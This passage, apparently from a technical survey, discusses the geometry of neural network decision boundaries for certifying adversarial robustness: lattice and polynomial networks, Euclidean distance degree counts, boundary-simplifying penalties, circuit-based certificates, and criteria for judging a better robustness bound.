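Suppose the network answers "yes" exactly when its output is positive. The output is positive where all the functions in at least one group are positive, so the "yes" region is a union of convex polytopes, one per group. For example, suppose the output is max(min(x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1), −x₁ − 2). Both functions in the first group are positive where x₁ and x₂ exceed 1, and the only function in the second group is positive where x₁ is below −2. At the origin the answer is "no", and the two polytopes are at ℓ2 distances of √2 and 2, so the robust radius is √2, or about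 1.41. With M groups, finding the radius requires solving M small convex problems, regardless of the number of inputs.

For an input labelled "yes", the nearest input labelled "no" must lie outside every polytope. To answer questions of this kind, Ferlez and colleagues go through the regions that the linear functions divide the input space into. The maximum number of regions for 64 functions is 2,081 when the input has two dimensions and over 200 trillion when it has 15.

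They compared verifiers on 240 lattice networks with two inputs and up to 16,384 units. Their own verifier settled one property for each network in a total of 17 seconds. Three general verifiers, with up to 300 seconds per property, settled between 153 and 193 of the 240. The general verifiers were at a disadvantage because most could not read the lattice structure, so the team had to rewrite the networks in an inefficient form. By 2026 the lead had disappeared on a benchmark of this type. Ladner and colleagues report that the two leading general tools solved every instance.

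The team also tested their verifier on networks with up to 30 inputs, and it finished within every time limit. They suspect that their random method of generating networks produced ones that were easy to verify. All these networks were synthetic and performed no task, so there is no accuracy to report.

Lattice networks look most useful as controllers, which often have only a few inputs. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) shows how to compute the exact set of states that a linear system can reach in one step under a lattice controller. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the network.

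Converting an existing network into a lattice can take a great deal of computation. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) points out that some deep networks compute a number of different linear functions that grows exponentially with the number of units. A lattice needs a copy of each one. For example, the folding network with 40 units in 20 layers has over a million linear pieces, each with a different linear function. Its lattice would be quick to query relative to its size, but it would have to contain all of those functions.

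### Counting the candidates for the nearest point

In a polynomial network, each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to a fixed power, such as the square or the cube. The decision boundary is then the set of solutions of a polynomial equation. At the boundary point nearest to an input x, the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. Other points can meet this condition too, so a program has to find all of them and choose the nearest.

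Alexandr and colleagues measure the difficulty of this search by the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of candidates for a typical x, including solutions in complex numbers. It is 2 for a circle, whose candidates are the nearest and farthest points, 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of h units that each compute the power p, they prove that it is typically

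p × (1 + (p − 1) + (p − 1)² + … + (p − 1)^(m−1)),

where m is the smaller of n and h.

With squares, this count is 2m, or at most 1,568 for an MNIST digit, and the search reduces to one equation with one unknown. Exact radii would therefore be practical even for images, but the boundary can only be a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid. With cubes, the count is 765 for eight inputs and exceeds 10²³⁶ for 784 inputs with at least as many hidden units. Keeping the hidden layer narrow avoids this growth. With only eight hidden units, the boundary depends on eight combinations of the inputs, so the count stays at 765 for any larger number of inputs.

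The program finds the candidates by starting from a simpler system of equations with known solutions, gradually changing it into the real one, and following each solution along the way. Alexandr and colleagues tested the method on networks with eight inputs, two classes, and six or ten hidden units. They trained these networks so that half of the 160 test cases contained a known adversarial example. The program found a counterexample in all 80 of those cases, taking about 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per case with squares and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubes. The data consisted of random points with random labels, so the tests give no evidence about accuracy on a real task.

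The method is exact only if the program loses none of the paths it follows. In separate calculations on a simplified form of attention, the team found that a naive version became numerically unstable and missed valid solutions. If a missed solution were the nearest boundary point, the program would overstate the robust radius. A certificate would therefore also need a check that the list of candidates is complete.

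### Shaping the boundary and choosing the distance

The fourth premise has good support. Certified training narrows intervals, and Croce and colleagues' penalty moves the walls of linear regions away from the data. Alexandr and colleagues add a penalty that simplifies the boundary's equation. They trained a network with squaring units on the XOR pattern, in which opposite quadrants of the plane share a label. Ordinary training gave a curved boundary with a distance degree of 4. The penalty turned it into two crossing lines, with a distance degree of 2.

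The difficulty is simplifying the boundary without losing accuracy. Two crossing lines separate the XOR classes perfectly, but few tasks can be solved with such a simple boundary. Certified training, for example, makes networks easier to verify but also makes them misclassify many more unmodified images.

The fifth premise often fails, because stickers, rotations and paraphrases can be large changes in every norm and still leave the meaning unchanged. In the malware certificates, for example, each input is one byte of a file, and an ℓ1 radius of r covers any change to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can change far more bytes than that just by reordering unrelated instructions.

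A good description would at least make it easier to change the distance measure. A list of polytopes does not depend on any norm, so a program could use the same list for ℓ2, ℓ∞, or a measure that weights some inputs more than others. The Euclidean distance degree is less flexible because it counts candidates only for ℓ2.

### Certificate, guidance and explanation

Geometry can help guarantee robustness even if nobody can describe a whole network. It does this most directly through a certificate, such as the tangent-plane formula for feature-convex networks. This formula uses only the score and its slope at one input, provided the score is known to be convex everywhere.

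A geometric quantity can also guide training or verification without being a valid bound itself. For example, Croce and colleagues' penalty made a mixed-integer solver many times faster. The solver supplied the proofs, so their validity did not depend on how well the penalty worked.

The third contribution is to explain why some networks are easy to verify. Leino does this for Lipschitz certificates by asking whether, for every decision boundary that a family of functions can form, some function in the family has that boundary and exact certificates. This is true for the family of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, but not for piecewise linear networks, because their boundaries have corners. The positive result is consistent with the hardness of verification, since the learner may choose which function to use for a given boundary. It proves that an easily certified function exists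 but does not provide a way to train one.

Relusplitter shows that part of the difficulty lies in how a network computes its function, which geometry cannot explain. Research on circuits addresses this part. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour of the whole.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably match the full network throughout a perturbation ball. Their program removes one component at a time and replaces its output with a constant. It then joins the remaining circuit to the full network, gives both the same input, and uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their scores never differ by more than a tolerance. If the proof fails, the program restores the component. In their experiments on image networks, circuits that existing methods had chosen by sampling stopped matching the network after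 tiny changes to the input.

A certificate for such a circuit could also apply to the full network. If every score of the circuit is within 0.1 of the network's, the two margins differ by at most 0.2. A proof that the circuit's margin stays above 0.2 throughout the ball would then certify the network as well. A small circuit would also help explain why the network is easy to verify there. This approach does not yet save work, because the verifier has to analyse the full network to prove that the circuit matches it.

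### What would count as success

A geometric description would succeed if it let us compute from the weights a tighter bound on the robust radius than present methods give with the same amount of compute, on networks accurate enough to be useful. The comparison should use the same network and test inputs for both methods. Otherwise, a better result might come from the network rather than the bound.

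A comparison at equal computing time has to include the time needed to build the description, divided among the queries. A build of 100 hours adds 36 seconds per image if it serves 10,000 images. VNN-COMP is a poor test of this because it sets a separate time limit for each instance, and the limits for a whole benchmark must total no more than six hours. Kaulen's larger runs are a better test. On the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN spent more than 16 days in total on images it left undecided. A description that took a week to build and then settled most of those images quickly would be a clear improvement.

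None of the three special architectures has passed such a test. Feature-convex networks come closest, since they perform real tasks and their certificates can be computed almost immediately. However, they protect only one of two classes, and they fit photographs poorly without extra features. The lattice and polynomial networks in these experiments performed no useful task.

The network also determines how much a better bound could gain. On a CNN-7 from certified training at 8/255, present verifiers already leave almost no test images undecided. A better bound could gain far more on De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7, which resists attacks on about two fifths of the test images, although the verifier could not prove any of them robust. A geometric bound that certified even a quarter of the test images on that network would improve on every present method.
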